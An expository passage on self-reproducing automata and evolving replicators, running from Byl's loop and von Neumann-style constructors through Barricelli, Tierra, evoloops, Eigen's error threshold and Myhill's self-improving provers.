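Byl counted 86 non-empty cells in Langton's loop, though a simpler starting pattern of 72 grows into it. He removed the inner wall of the sheath and let the outer wall guide the signals, so they no longer needed a 0 behind them. He used one signal instead of two to make a left turn and merged the tasks of states 5 and 6. These changes left six states. His best-known loop has four cells of instructions inside eight cells of sheath, and it copies itself in 25 steps.

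He also made smaller patterns, but each reduction below 11 cells required extra rules or had some other drawback. The 12-cell loop uses 57 rules, including defaults that cover many cases at once, while Langton's loop uses 108 when simplified in the same way. With 63 rules, a 10-cell pattern makes two exact copies and then stops reproducing. With 59 rules, an 8-cell pattern produces an 11-cell offspring, which copies itself exactly but never makes another 8-cell pattern.

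Byl's loop is also less flexible than Langton's. One can enlarge Langton's loop by lengthening its sides and adding a matching number of "7 0" instructions, but according to cp4space, no set of instructions other than the original one works in a Byl loop.

Others tried to make small loops do useful work as well as reproduce. *Toward a viable, self-reproducing universal computer* (Perrier, Sipper and Zahnd, 1996) divided earlier systems into machines that could do elaborate tasks but were too complex to simulate, and simple ones that could only reproduce. The paper's loop carries a program that can compute anything a Turing machine can. The program plays a role like that of von Neumann's D, the additional machine that a replicator carries. But Sayama and Nehaniv call such computing power an inessential "add-on", because the loops do not use it to reproduce or to pass on variations.

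### Running the large machines

When Langton published his loop, nobody was known to have run either von Neumann's machine or Codd's. Umberto Pesavento, an Italian school student, implemented the first working universal constructor in 1994 with the physicist Renato Nobili. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* uses 32 cell states, three more than von Neumann's design. The extra states let two signals cross in a confluent cell, so he did not need the coded channels von Neumann had used to avoid crossing wires. He also used confluent cells as one-bit memories and redesigned most of the control circuits.

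The machine reads its whole tape three times. On the first pass, its writing arm advances one cell for every digit, which measures out the space for the new tape. On the second pass, it copies the tape digit by digit while the arm retreats. On the third, it reads the digits in groups of five as instructions, builds the new machine and sends it a starting pulse.

The machine is slow mostly because it passes over its tape three times. To read the nth cell, a signal has to travel n cells out and n cells back. For a tape of N cells, these trips add up to about N² steps per pass, or 3N² in all. Pesavento's machine has a body of 6,329 cells and a tape of 145,315 cells, and a tape of that length takes about 63 billion steps. This agrees with the figure people later obtained for a full cycle. At 1,000 steps a second, a full cycle would take two years.

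Pesavento did not see his machine replicate. Freitas and Merkle report that the computers available to him could not handle the full tape. His article gives a total of 449,127 steps, but that is for a demonstration file whose phase lengths imply a tape of only a few hundred cells.

Full runs became practical with Golly, a free program for simulating cellular automata, which from 2008 could apply the hashlife method to these grids. Hashlife stores the result of each block it computes and reuses it whenever the same block recurs. This makes simulation much faster for a machine that consists mostly of repetitive wires and tape, and Pesavento's machine replicates in minutes on a desktop computer.

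In 2008 William Buckley published replicators that work under von Neumann's original 29-state rule, without the crossing states. Unlike Pesavento's, they return to their starting condition, so they can reproduce again. Golly includes a complete replicator for each of the two rules.

Hutton (2010) built Codd's machine after finding several errors in the design and correcting them with minor changes to the machine and the rule. The body is 22,254 cells wide and 55,601 high. Golly runs it at 50 million steps a second, but Hutton estimated that one copy would take 1,000 years, so nobody has watched a full cycle. He thought Codd would probably have been appalled that anyone had built it, because Codd meant the design only as a proof that such a machine exists. John Devore had already reduced it to fewer than 100,000 cells in 1973 by adjusting Codd's rule, and his version does run.

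| Machine | States per cell | Body, in cells | Tape, in cells | Steps per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesavento and Nobili, 1994 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Codd, as built by Hutton | 8 | Over 45 million, without sheaths | 208 million | About 1.6 × 10¹⁸, from Hutton's estimate |

### A replicator in the Game of Life

The British mathematician John Conway's Game of Life has only two states, live and dead, and all eight cells around a cell affect its next state. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Conway sketched a universal constructor for this grid, but nobody built that design. Dave Greene published the first replicator, in three versions, on 23 November 2013.

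Greene's pattern stores its instructions in the timing of gliders rather than on a stationary tape. Gliders are groups of five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid, and here they circulate between two ends of the pattern, much as signals circulate in Langton's loop. LifeWiki's *Linear propagator* gives the size of the first version as 290,096 live cells, nearly all of them in gliders, spread over a square almost 15 million cells wide. After 237,228,340 steps, the pattern returns to its original state and a copy stands 256 cells to the north.

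The third version fits into a square a quarter as wide and makes a copy in 88,965,198 steps. The gliders go round three times, twice to build the new machinery and once to copy themselves. The first version still runs fastest in Golly because its gliders mostly cross empty space alone. In the smaller versions, the gliders constantly pass one another, so hashlife has to store many more different blocks.

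LifeWiki calls the pattern only "arguably" the first replicator in Life, because each parent has a single child, which then blocks it. In b3s23life's *New Technology from the Replicator Project* (2013), three days after the release, Greene himself found this unsatisfactory and thought a replicator that fills the plane would be closer to what von Neumann and Conway had intended. Moore's test does not settle the matter, because it requires ever more copies, whether or not those copies can still reproduce. Even a single line of descent can pass if the earlier members survive unchanged.

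A replicator without this limit followed in 2018. cp4space describes a machine in Life that can build up to four copies, one on each side, and then destroys itself. It reads signals from its neighbours and looks up what to do in a table, so a designer can program a colony of them to imitate many other cellular automata.

### Rules that copy anything

Copying can also be very easy. Around 1961, according to Wolfram Science's *Self-reproduction*, the American computer scientist Edward Fredkin noticed a simple rule that copies patterns. In a one-dimensional version, each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. The pattern 1101 then develops as follows:

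```
Step 0   0000 1101 0000
Step 1   0001 1100 1000
Step 2   0011 0111 0100
Step 3   0111 0101 0010
Step 4   1101 0000 1101
```

The rule adds the values of a cell's two neighbours and keeps only whether the sum is odd or even. Over two steps, a cell's own value enters the sum twice and cancels, which leaves the values two places to either side. After four steps only the values four places away remain, after eight steps only those eight places away, and so on. Any pattern narrower than that distance therefore reappears on both sides. In two dimensions the same rule copies pictures, including a photograph of Fredkin, according to cp4space.

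These patterns pass Moore's test, but they do nothing to produce their copies. Langton described a similar rule that turns one live cell into five isolated ones. He said the grid's "physics" had reproduced the cell, and argued that a single cell could never be said to reproduce itself.

Sayama and Nehaniv give a borderline case from biology, the prion, which is a misfolded protein that makes healthy proteins of the same kind misfold too. If a prion counts as an individual that replicates, they argue, so does a single active cell that switches on its neighbours.

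Langton wanted to exclude passive copying but not the help that every replicator gets from its surroundings, so he required the parent to bear the main responsibility for making the copy. His practical test was that the system must use its stored information both as instructions to carry out and as data to copy. Von Neumann had instead required heritable variation. The two criteria give different results:

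| Case | Moore: ever more exact copies | Langton: instructions copied and executed | Von Neumann: heritable variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | Yes, for repeated units of its pattern | No | Doubtful |
| Pattern under Fredkin's rule | Yes | No | Yes, taken literally |
| Langton's loop | Yes | Yes | No |
| Universal constructor | Yes, if the copies do not disrupt one another | Yes | Yes |

A crystal has no instructions, so it fails Langton's test. Von Neumann meant his own criterion to exclude crystals too, but whether it does depends on the crystal. Some flaws continue from layer to layer as a crystal grows, and one could call that inheritance.

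Fredkin's rule is a harder case for von Neumann's criterion. If 1101 is changed to 1001, the rule copies 1001 just as faithfully, so the change is heritable. But these patterns have no influence on their own reproduction. Patterns of the same size all copy at the same rate, so selection has no differences to act on. Von Neumann's original machine has a milder form of this weakness, since a better D does not help it reproduce either. But the machine does the copying itself, so one can imagine a D that would help.

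Langton's loop, by contrast, carries out and copies its instructions, but Sayama and Nehaniv conclude that it has no viable heritable variation. Larger loops also reproduce, so a designer could replace one kind with another. However, von Neumann thought of a mutation as a change to one element, and each of Langton's instructions occupies two cells.

The universal constructor passes both Langton's test and von Neumann's, but a machine can replicate itself without passing both. Laing's machines copy themselves by inspection and can pass on changes, but they fail Langton's test because they have no permanent set of instructions. Langton's test identifies one way a machine can direct its own copying, while von Neumann's identifies something a line of machines needs in order to evolve.

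### Does Byl's loop refute the threshold?

Byl's loop seems to contradict von Neumann's belief in a complexity threshold, and especially his guess that the minimum number of parts was "in the millions". Its twelve cells copy themselves exactly, without any loss of complication. If the threshold concerned copying alone, the loop would refute it, and Fredkin's rule would do so even more simply.

One possible defence, which has some merit, is that the complexity of the small loops lies in the rule rather than in the loops themselves. Chou and Reggia (1997), in *Emergence of self-replicating structures in a cellular automata space*, note that earlier models used rules that work for only one particular structure, and Byl chose his rules to suit his loops. Sayama and Nehaniv doubt that the smallest loops differ much from the trivial cases, except to an observer who knows how their inventors arrived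 at them. But von Neumann's machine also depends on an elaborate grid, since his rule is much longer than Byl's.

A better defence is that von Neumann's threshold applies only to machines capable of heritable variation. Byl's loop can't vary in this way, because only one set of instructions works.

This preserves the idea of a threshold but not von Neumann's number for it. Pesavento's constructor needs about 152,000 cells, including its tape, and a version that Adam Goucher and Buckley made in 2012 needs fewer than 13,000. The comparison with von Neumann's number is loose, because he was guessing about parts such as girders and muscles, and a cell with 32 possible states may do the work of more than one of them. Heritable variation doesn't require a universal constructor either, since Hiroki Sayama's evoloops of 1999, descendants of Langton's loop, evolve without one. If there is a threshold,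 it must concern how far a line of machines can continue to grow more complicated, which neither the number of cells nor the ability to make a copy measures.

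## Experiments with replicators that evolve, from 1953

Letting replicators vary and compete is one way to find out how complicated a line of them can become. Nils Aall Barricelli (1912–1993), an Italian-Norwegian scientist with a theory about the origin of genes, began doing this in 1953. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli*, von Neumann invited him to Princeton. There he used the computer von Neumann had built, working at night when nobody needed it for defence calculations. His first report appeared in an Italian journal in 1954. To the best of Taylor and Bianchi's knowledge, it was the first publication on experiments in computational evolution (*A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, 2026). The report remained obscure, and an English version, *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, came out only in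 2026.

### Numbers that need each other

Von Neumann had asked how parts that cannot reproduce could form a machine that can, whereas Barricelli started with elements that already reproduce and asked how they could become complicated. His experiments took place on a row of squares, each empty or holding a positive or negative whole number.

In the first version, which Barricelli worked out by hand, every number copied itself at every step. A 3 stayed where it was and placed a copy three squares to the right, while a −3 placed its copy three squares to the left. When two numbers landed in the same square, a rule replaced them with a new number, which served as a mutation. The numbers best suited to these conditions spread and the others died out, so reproduction, mutation and selection were all present. But in *Numerical testing of evolution theories*, Barricelli (1962) remarked that the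 numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He concluded that Darwin's principle needed a supplement.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a single number has no parts to add to and so could not have grown more complicated under any kind of selection. Von Neumann's chain of instructions does not have this limit if it can get longer.

Barricelli added symbiosis because he believed that genes descend from independent, virus-like organisms that joined together. His new rule made numbers depend on one another. A number n moves n squares without leaving a copy behind. If a different number m occupied its new square one step earlier, a second n appears m squares from where the first one started. The same test applies to the square where the second n lands, so a number can gain several copies in one step.

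Under this rule a 1 on its own moves to the right forever and never multiplies. A 1 followed by a −1, one of Barricelli's simplest organisms, gains a pair at every step:

```
Step 0     .   .   1  -1   .   .
Step 1     .   1  -1   1  -1   .
Step 2     1  -1   1  -1   1  -1
```

In the first step, the 1 moves into the square that the −1 occupied, so a second 1 appears one square to the left of where the first 1 started. The −1 gains its second copy from the 1 in the same way.

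Longer groups formed without anybody designing them. Barricelli tossed coins to fill a row with 1, −1 and empty squares, and several kinds of organism appeared within a hundred steps. Where the organisms (9, −11, 1, −7) and (5, −11, 1, −3) met, they produced (5, −11, 1, −7), which has one distinctive number from each parent. Groups with many numbers deleted often restored the full pattern together, though none could have done so alone. Barricelli called one organism a parasite because it reproduced properly only beside (1, −1), which it gradually destroyed.

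### Five thousand generations

The Princeton computer held 512 squares joined in a ring. In its first long runs, one primitive organism filled the ring within a few hundred generations. Mutation then stopped because different numbers no longer collided.

Barricelli avoided this problem by varying the surroundings. He applied different mutation rules in different parts of a ring, ran several rings in parallel with slightly different rules of reproduction, and swapped stretches of 50 to 100 numbers between the rings every 200 or 500 generations. Runs then continued for more than 5,000 generations. In the run he described most fully, organisms made of multiples of 3 gave way to organisms made of multiples of 6. After generation 1,800, these had a pattern that repeated every 72 numbers.

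To test for progress, he put organisms from different dates into the same ring. One from generation 5,000 wiped out its relative from generation 1,800 in fewer than 30 generations. In a second contest, the genes of an organism from generation 4,000 replaced those of one from generation 2,500 in 35 generations. These results are good evidence that selection had made the organisms better competitors under the conditions they had evolved in.

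The evidence on complexity is more mixed. Barricelli reported "greater and greater complexity", and the repeating patterns did become much longer. But their length then stayed at 72, evolution slowed, and a single family eventually took over every ring. The experimenter supplied the variety that kept the run going. Barricelli admitted that he did not fully understand why the method had worked, and later attempts usually failed unless he reused the same combination of rules.

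In *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) repeated some of these experiments and extended them to two dimensions, which Barricelli had suggested but apparently never tried. Cooperative groups again formed and persisted as replicating units. According to their summary of Barricelli's findings, worlds with one uniform rule produced organisms but not open-ended evolution, while worlds whose rules varied from place to place stayed active for longer.

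### Playing for a place

In 1959 and 1960 Barricelli used an IBM 704 computer in New York to give his organisms the ability to play a board game called Tac Tix. Unlike von Neumann's machine D, this extra ability helped them to reproduce. When two organisms tried to copy a number into the same square, the program used a stretch of sixteen numbers in each as its strategy for the game, and the winner took the square.

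Over 2,300 generations the quality of play improved by a small but statistically significant amount. The improvement was not consistent across runs, and in at least one run a parasite appeared that relied on its host to play and disrupted the host's further progress.

Selection could thus improve a skill other than copying, but only the one Barricelli had chosen. He had also fixed the code that turned numbers into moves, whereas in von Neumann's design the machinery that reads the description can change. *From Idea to Reality* cites a related objection by Alexander Galloway, that a ready-made game restricts evolution because it does not change along with the players. Barricelli seems to have seen the problem. In 1987 he proposed that organisms should be able to evolve structures, such as membranes, that would help them by changing their surroundings under the ordinary rules of their world.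 He left the programming to others.

### Tierra

The American ecologist Thomas Ray used computer programs as his organisms. In Tierra, which he described in 1991, he placed one program in an otherwise blank block of memory. The program copied itself into free space one instruction at a time, and both programs then did the same. When the memory was full, the system deleted older programs. Occasional random errors altered the copies, and the system had no formula for choosing which programs to favour.

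The programs evolved to reproduce faster, partly by becoming shorter. Suppose copying takes ten steps per instruction and every program gets an equal share of processor time. A program of 80 instructions, the length of Ray's original, then needs 800 steps to make a copy, and a program of 40 needs 400. If nothing else limits them, after 8,000 steps one long program has become 1,024 (2¹⁰), while one short program has become about a million (2²⁰). Ray found self-sufficient programs as short as 22 instructions. He could remove the advantage of being short by giving programs processor time in proportion to their length.

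Some programs became shorter by losing part of their code. One parasite of 45 instructions had no copying routine and used a neighbour's. Programs that resisted such parasites evolved next, followed by others that exploited the parasites to reproduce. Such a population is more complicated than the single program it started from, even though many of its members are simpler. Evolution also made some programs more intricate. In one line, the copying loop grew longer and moved three instructions on each round instead of one. Selection kept this change because it sped up copying by reducing the steps needed per instruction.

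Taylor reports that every run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which the only new variants were neutral, meaning they reproduced no better or worse than before. He points out that the programming language limited what could happen. It let a program find, read and execute code in a neighbour's memory, which made parasitism possible, but it offered few other ways for programs to affect one another.

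### Loops that collide

Selection also shortened the evoloops, replicators that Hiroki Sayama introduced in a cellular automaton in 1999. He based them on Langton's self-copying loop, which could not evolve because collisions ruined it and dead loops clogged the grid.

Sayama first dealt with the clogging by adding a "dissolving" state. It appears whenever cells meet in an arrangement that the rule does not otherwise cover, then spreads through the connected active cells and erases them, freeing space for new loops. He then revised the rule, which gives each cell nine possible states, so that loops could survive more kinds of disturbance. When two loops collide, the instructions inside them sometimes change, and a loop that still works passes the altered instructions to its offspring.

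The grid's rule has no terms for individuals, fitness or selection. It also involves no chance, so the same starting pattern always leads to the same history. Sayama and Nehaniv count this as the first case of replicators that meet von Neumann's criterion and evolve by natural selection. The collisions also supply the internal source of mutations that von Neumann's own example lacked.

Small loops outcompeted large ones, probably because they copy themselves faster and take up less space. Evoloops work much like Langton's loop, whose sides are seven cells long. Each side of a new Langton loop takes 35 steps, or one lap of the parent (28) plus seven. For sides of n cells, this becomes 4n + n = 5n steps per side, or about 20n for the whole loop. A loop with sides half as long therefore copies itself in about half the time, and roughly four such loops fit into the space of one larger loop.

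Chris Salzberg and Sayama recorded the instructions of every replicator that appeared in the simulations and found far more genetic diversity than anyone had expected. It kept changing long after the loops had reached their smallest size, the point at which evolution had for some years seemed to end. Measuring size alone would not have shown these changes. The new arrangements of instructions in the smallest loops are evidence of continued variety, but they do not amount to the growth in capability that von Neumann was interested in.

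Later versions changed how loops interacted. Sayama gave loops ways to protect themselves, which helped more species coexist. Nicolas Oros and Chrystopher Nehaniv's "sexyloops" exchange instructions when they collide. In one version, this ability is heritable and persists over many generations.

### Editing von Neumann's tape

Yinusa and Nehaniv tested von Neumann's machine itself in 2011 by changing the tape of a self-reproducing automaton of his design. Evoloops do not test it because they are not universal constructors. Sayama and Nehaniv describe three kinds of result from the tape changes. Some changes were lethal because the parent failed to finish reproducing or produced an offspring that did not work. Others were neutral and passed to later generations. A third kind made the line of machines more complex without stopping it from reproducing.

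This agrees well with what von Neumann said in 1949 about mutations in different parts of the description, and gives concrete examples of the paths in McMullin's network of working replicators. However, the researchers chose and introduced the edits themselves, and nothing selected the more complex machines over the simpler ones. The test therefore confirms that the descendants of such a machine can be more complex than their ancestors, but it doesn't show how often unguided changes would have this effect.

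Nobody had gone further with the machine by 2024, when Sayama and Nehaniv listed the next steps as open problems. The machines would have to produce several active offspring and withstand noise and collisions before anyone could watch a population of them evolve. Computing time is also an obstacle, because at 63 billion steps per copy, a thousand generations of Pesavento's version would take 63 trillion steps.

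### The error threshold

Copying errors limit how long a description can become, even where a longer one would be useful. The German chemist Manfred Eigen calculated this limit in 1971 while working on the origin of life.

Let the best description in a population have L symbols, and let u be the chance of miscopying any one of them. The chance that a whole copy is free of errors is

(1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL).

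Suppose that the best type reproduces s times as fast as all the others. Most of its offspring may be defective, so it can hold its place only if its perfect copies alone outpace the rest:

s × e^(−uL) > 1, and therefore L < ln(s) / u.

If s = 10 and the description has 150,000 symbols, slightly more than the tape of Pesavento's machine, u must stay below ln(10) / 150,000 ≈ 2.303 / 150,000, or about 1.5 errors in 100,000 symbols. The table shows how sharp this limit is. Its last column gives the share of the population that has the best description once the balance has settled, which is (s × e^(−uL) − 1) / (s − 1).

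| Errors per 100,000 symbols | Average errors per copy | Perfect copies | Perfect copies × 10 | Share of the best type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 22% | 2.2 | 14% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 10.5% | 1.05 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 5% | 0.5 | None |

A greater advantage helps surprisingly little, because the error rate that the population can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of s. Raising s from 10 to 100 doubles that rate, while doubling the length of the description halves it.

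The formula assumes that the population is so large that chance does not matter, and that errors are independent and equally likely at every symbol. It also assumes that any description with an error reproduces at the same slower rate, that no later error restores the best description, and that each offspring has only one parent. The assumption that every error is harmful is the least realistic for von Neumann's machine, because he expected some mutations to be harmless. If only 15,000 of the 150,000 symbols matter, the tolerable error rate is ten times higher.

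The formula also shows a weakness in his design. The extra machine D gives its owner no reproductive advantage, so for D's part of the description s is 1 and ln(s) is 0. Selection cannot preserve that part at any error rate above zero. Machines with faulty reproductive machinery would disappear, but errors in D would accumulate over generations. Selection could maintain or improve D only if D helped its owner reproduce.

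More accurate copying raises the limit on the description's length. If a machine keeps three separate copies of its description and goes by the majority at each symbol, an error gets through only when two of the three are wrong in the same place, which happens with a probability of about 3u². With one error in a thousand symbols and s = 10, plain copying can sustain about 2,300 symbols. Majority voting reduces the error rate to about three in a million and raises the limit to about 770,000. But the machine needs more tape and a device to compare the copies, and its description has to include that device. This was a difficulty for the first living things, because accurate copying requires elaborate machinery, and a description long enough to specify that machinery can't be sustained without accurate copying.

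Eigen and Peter Schuster later suggested cooperation as a solution. In their "hypercycle", several short replicators form a ring in which each one helps the next to reproduce, so that together they hold more information than any could alone. The idea resembles Barricelli's symbiosis and, like his runs, is vulnerable to parasites. A replicator that accepts help and gives none can destroy the whole ring.

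Von Neumann proposed a minimum level of complication that a machine needs to keep its descendants from declining, whereas Eigen found a maximum, which depends on how accurately the replicator copies and how much its complexity helps it. A line of machines that keeps growing more complicated therefore has to keep raising this maximum.

### Replicators from random programs

The experiments with Tierra and von Neumann's tape began with a replicator that somebody had written. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started from random programs instead, using variants of Brainfuck, a programming language with only a handful of instructions. They took two programs from a large pool, joined them end to end and ran them as one, so that each half could overwrite the other. They then separated the two and returned them to the pool. Programs that copied themselves over their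 partners often appeared after a time and took over. Ashford and colleagues stress that this required only interaction between programs, without any measure of fitness.

Barricelli's coin tosses had already produced replicators in his world, and under a slightly different rule, Sayama's evoloops can also arise from a starting pattern that contains none. A short replicator is possible in all these worlds because the world itself provides much of what copying requires. Barricelli's rule moves and copies the numbers, and the language in the 2024 experiments has instructions that copy a symbol from one place to another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a language in which replicators are possible, but none appeared. Von Neumann had left the first replicator unexplained. It looks much less improbable in a world where copying is a basic operation, but these results are weak evidence about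 worlds where it is not.

Ashford and colleagues note another limit, which also applies to Tierra. The interpreter, which carries out the programs' instructions, is fixed, so the programs cannot evolve a new way of reading their own code.

### Continuous worlds

Other researchers have replaced the grid's separate states with smoothly varying ones, broadly as von Neumann had planned for his continuous model. The best-known example is Lenia, which Bert Chan introduced in 2019. It developed from Conway's Game of Life, but each cell holds a value on a continuous scale and responds to a whole region around it. Many of its patterns look like microscopic animals. They move, hold together when they meet, and sometimes replicate. They are also sturdier than patterns in the Game of Life, where changing one cell usually destroys a structure.

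Stability of this kind could help evolution, since a replicator that falls apart at the first disturbance cannot pass on a useful change. But Sayama and Nehaniv judge that most of these systems have only replicated, without evolving by variation and selection. Lana Sinapayen trained neural cellular automata, in which a small neural network serves as the rule, to replicate given patterns, and the copies gradually drifted away from the original, a step towards variation. Erwan Plantec and colleagues, and Chan in later work, let the parameters of the rule differ from place to place, spread and mutate, so several species can live in one world.

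In these last systems, the inherited information is a set of numbers attached to each location. Unlike von Neumann's tape, it is not a structure in the world that a machine has to read and copy. This makes variation much easier to obtain. Sayama and Nehaniv say the effect of this difference on how far evolution can go is not yet well understood.

### Making complexity pay

When replicators compete only at copying, every additional part takes time, space and materials, and adds another place where errors can occur. A part persists only if it leads to enough extra descendants to make up for this. Tierra's longer copying loop did, but most additions do not, and in a simple world the additions that could soon run out. The obvious remedy is to make complicated abilities useful.

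In Avida, which Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Chris Adami developed in 1993, the organisms are self-copying programs like those of Tierra, but a program that solves a set logical problem gets more processor time and so reproduces faster. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine logical functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest function evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only that function, it evolved in none of another 50. Complicated abilities can therefore evolve from simpler ones if the intermediate steps are also useful, much as McMullin's account requires. But as Taylor objects, the experimenters had built the drive towards complexity into the list of rewards, and nothing in the system adds to that list once it is exhausted.

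Competition between evolving creatures can keep changing what they need to do to succeed. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved pairs of simulated creatures that fought for possession of a cube in a three-dimensional world with realistic physics. Every improvement on one side made the task harder for the other, and the creatures evolved a variety of elaborate bodies and tactics. Taylor ranks this among the most impressive results in the field and credits much of the success to the physics, which allowed far more kinds of interaction than a programming language does. However, the creatures were not replicators in von Neumann's sense, because Sims chose the contest and his program did the breeding.

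A changing environment may have a similar effect. Barricelli's patchwork of rules kept his organisms evolving. In a 2017 study that did not involve replicators, Alyssa Adams and colleagues found that simple cellular automata keep producing new behaviour if their rules change in response to their own state. Sayama and Nehaniv consider dynamic environments a promising remedy but doubt that they would work indefinitely. Nearly all the evolving systems of this type that they reviewed ended up dominated by one or a few species.

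The experiments may just have been too small. Most populations that Taylor reviewed had a few hundred or a few thousand members, and the largest had about 12,000, whereas surveys of wild species suggest that a typical species needs about 5,000 individuals to survive. Taylor accepts that size matters but thinks the designs are also at fault. The organisms have a fixed basic structure, cannot develop new senses or new ways of acting, and do not have to gather the materials and energy for their offspring. If Taylor is right, larger computers will not be enough, and replicators, mutation and selection also need an environment with more for the replicators to exploit.

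The matter is harder to settle because researchers don't agree on how to recognise growing complexity. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a measure called high-order entropy, which is high for data that contain many different symbols but have enough structure to be easy to compress. Sayama and Nehaniv suggest checking whether a population keeps getting harder to simulate as it evolves. Either measure could rise without the organisms becoming better at any task, so neither would supply the definition of "efficiency" that is missing from von Neumann's manuscript.

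## Proofs that a machine can build a more capable successor, from 1964

The set of theorems a machine can prove is a narrow but exact measure of what it can do. In *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964), John Myhill, who had proved the converse of Moore's theorem a year earlier, described a line of machines in which each can prove more theorems than its parent. Unlike the evolving populations, this line doesn't depend on lucky mutations or competition.

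Sayama places the paper among the applications of Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program access its own full text. The simplest way to make a machine's offspring a better prover relies on this access, because the machine must write down a statement about its own axioms.

### A line of better provers

A machine derives theorems one after another from a set of axioms, T. T must cover whole-number arithmetic, and a machine must be able to list T's axioms. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for counting, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent set of axioms is useless, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

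Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to write an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, a machine could check the proof, so T would also prove "T proves G". This is the negation of G, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true.

Gödel's second theorem follows because T is strong enough to formalize this argument. T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do. So a consistent T cannot prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) puts the theorem in terms of a machine that lists the theorems of T and stops only if it finds a contradiction. If T is consistent, the machine runs forever, but T cannot prove that it will.

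A line of improving provers can then use the theories

T₀ = T and Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ).

1. The founder, M₀, derives theorems from T₀.
2. It reads its own axioms and writes out the statement Con(T₀). This is clerical work, and M₀ does not have to know whether the statement is true.
3. It adds the statement to the axioms in the description of its offspring and builds M₁, which derives theorems from T₁.
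4. M₁ does the same with T₁, and so on.

Each machine has all its parent's axioms, so it can prove everything its parent can. It can also prove that its parent's theory is consistent, which the parent cannot. Von Neumann had already dealt with the construction step, since a universal constructor can assemble each new machine from the altered description.

The founder's axioms must be true of the whole numbers, not merely consistent. Suppose that M₀ starts with Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, this theory is consistent. M₁ inherits the false axiom and adds the claim that M₀'s theory is consistent. Since that theory includes Peano arithmetic, the new claim contradicts the inherited axiom, and M₁ can prove every statement. M₁ is then the best possible prover by number of theorems, but nobody could learn anything from its proofs.

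Even with true axioms, the gains are narrow. Goodstein's theorem, proved in 1944 with assumptions somewhat stronger than Peano arithmetic, says that certain sequences of whole numbers grow enormously at first but always reach zero. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the theorem. No machine in a line that starts from Peano arithmetic can prove it either, even if the machines keep improving forever, because consistency statements do not help to prove that such long processes end.

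### What the founder could already print

M₀ could also simulate all its descendants, since the rule for producing them is fixed. It would run M₁ for one step, then M₁ and M₂ for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, so it would never have to finish running one machine before starting the next. M₀'s list would eventually include every theorem that any descendant proves.

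However, a machine can print a theorem without being able to prove it from its own axioms. M₀ can prove that M₅ proves some statement X, because it can show the whole computation, but it cannot conclude from this that X is true unless it assumes that M₅'s axioms are true. M₅ is therefore more capable than M₀ if capability means what a machine can prove from its own axioms, but not if it means everything the machine can print.

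A designer could just as well give the founder the whole line's axioms at the start. That founder would match all the descendants combined, but it still could not prove its own consistency, so another line could begin above it. Turing had studied such extended sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He found that for every true statement of the form "this machine never stops", some extension of the sequence just beyond the first infinite stage proves it. But many different programs describe that stage, and finding one that proves a given statement is as hard as determining whether the statement is true.

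Barry McMullin had a more general reason to doubt that deduction can produce growth. In his 1992 doctoral thesis he followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that deduction only makes explicit what somebody's knowledge already implied. On this view, knowledge grows only when somebody makes a conjecture that goes beyond it and the conjecture is then tested against the world. This seems too strict for a machine with limited time. The rules of chess imply the best move in every position, but a player who works it out has gained something. The view does fit the line of provers in one respect, because Con(T) does not follow from T. Each machine therefore gives its offspring a conjecture that nothing in the procedure tests.

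### How much a closed line can add

Description length gives a second way to measure the founder's contribution. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) uses it to define self-reproduction and lists the standard facts about it. Two of those facts are enough to limit what a closed line can add.

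Suppose that the machines live in a deterministic world which receives nothing from outside, and that the world is empty at the start apart from M₀. Someone who knows M₀ and the number n can find the machine in generation n by running the world forward and waiting. A program for Mₙ therefore needs only a description of M₀, a description of n, and a fixed set of instructions for running the world:

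K(Mₙ) ≤ K(M₀) + K(n) + c

The constant c covers the instructions and depends on neither n nor M₀. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits, and the program also has to mark where the number ends, so

K(n) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂(log₂ n) + another constant.

For the millionth generation, the number takes 20 bits and the marking about 9 more, so the machine's shortest description can exceed the founder's by at most about 29 bits plus the constants. For the billionth generation, the limit is about 40 bits plus the constants. A line of machines like Myhill's is an example, because "start with T₀ and add the consistency statement n times" completely describes the axioms of Mₙ, even though a full list of them would be long.

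The bound implies that a gain of b bits takes roughly 2ᵇ generations, so a gain of 100 bits takes about 10³⁰. Blind enumeration can achieve this rate. If the nth machine carries the nth string of binary digits, the line will eventually include the blueprint of every possible machine.

Natural selection in a closed, deterministic world is subject to the same limit, even when families branch. If every machine has two offspring, generation n has 2ⁿ members, and picking out one of them can take n bits. But the starting conditions also determine which members prosper. Anyone who can run the world forward can therefore pick out a successful machine with a short description, "the most common machine at time t", so the limit holds with t in place of n. This applies to Sayama's evoloops, whose history involves no chance.

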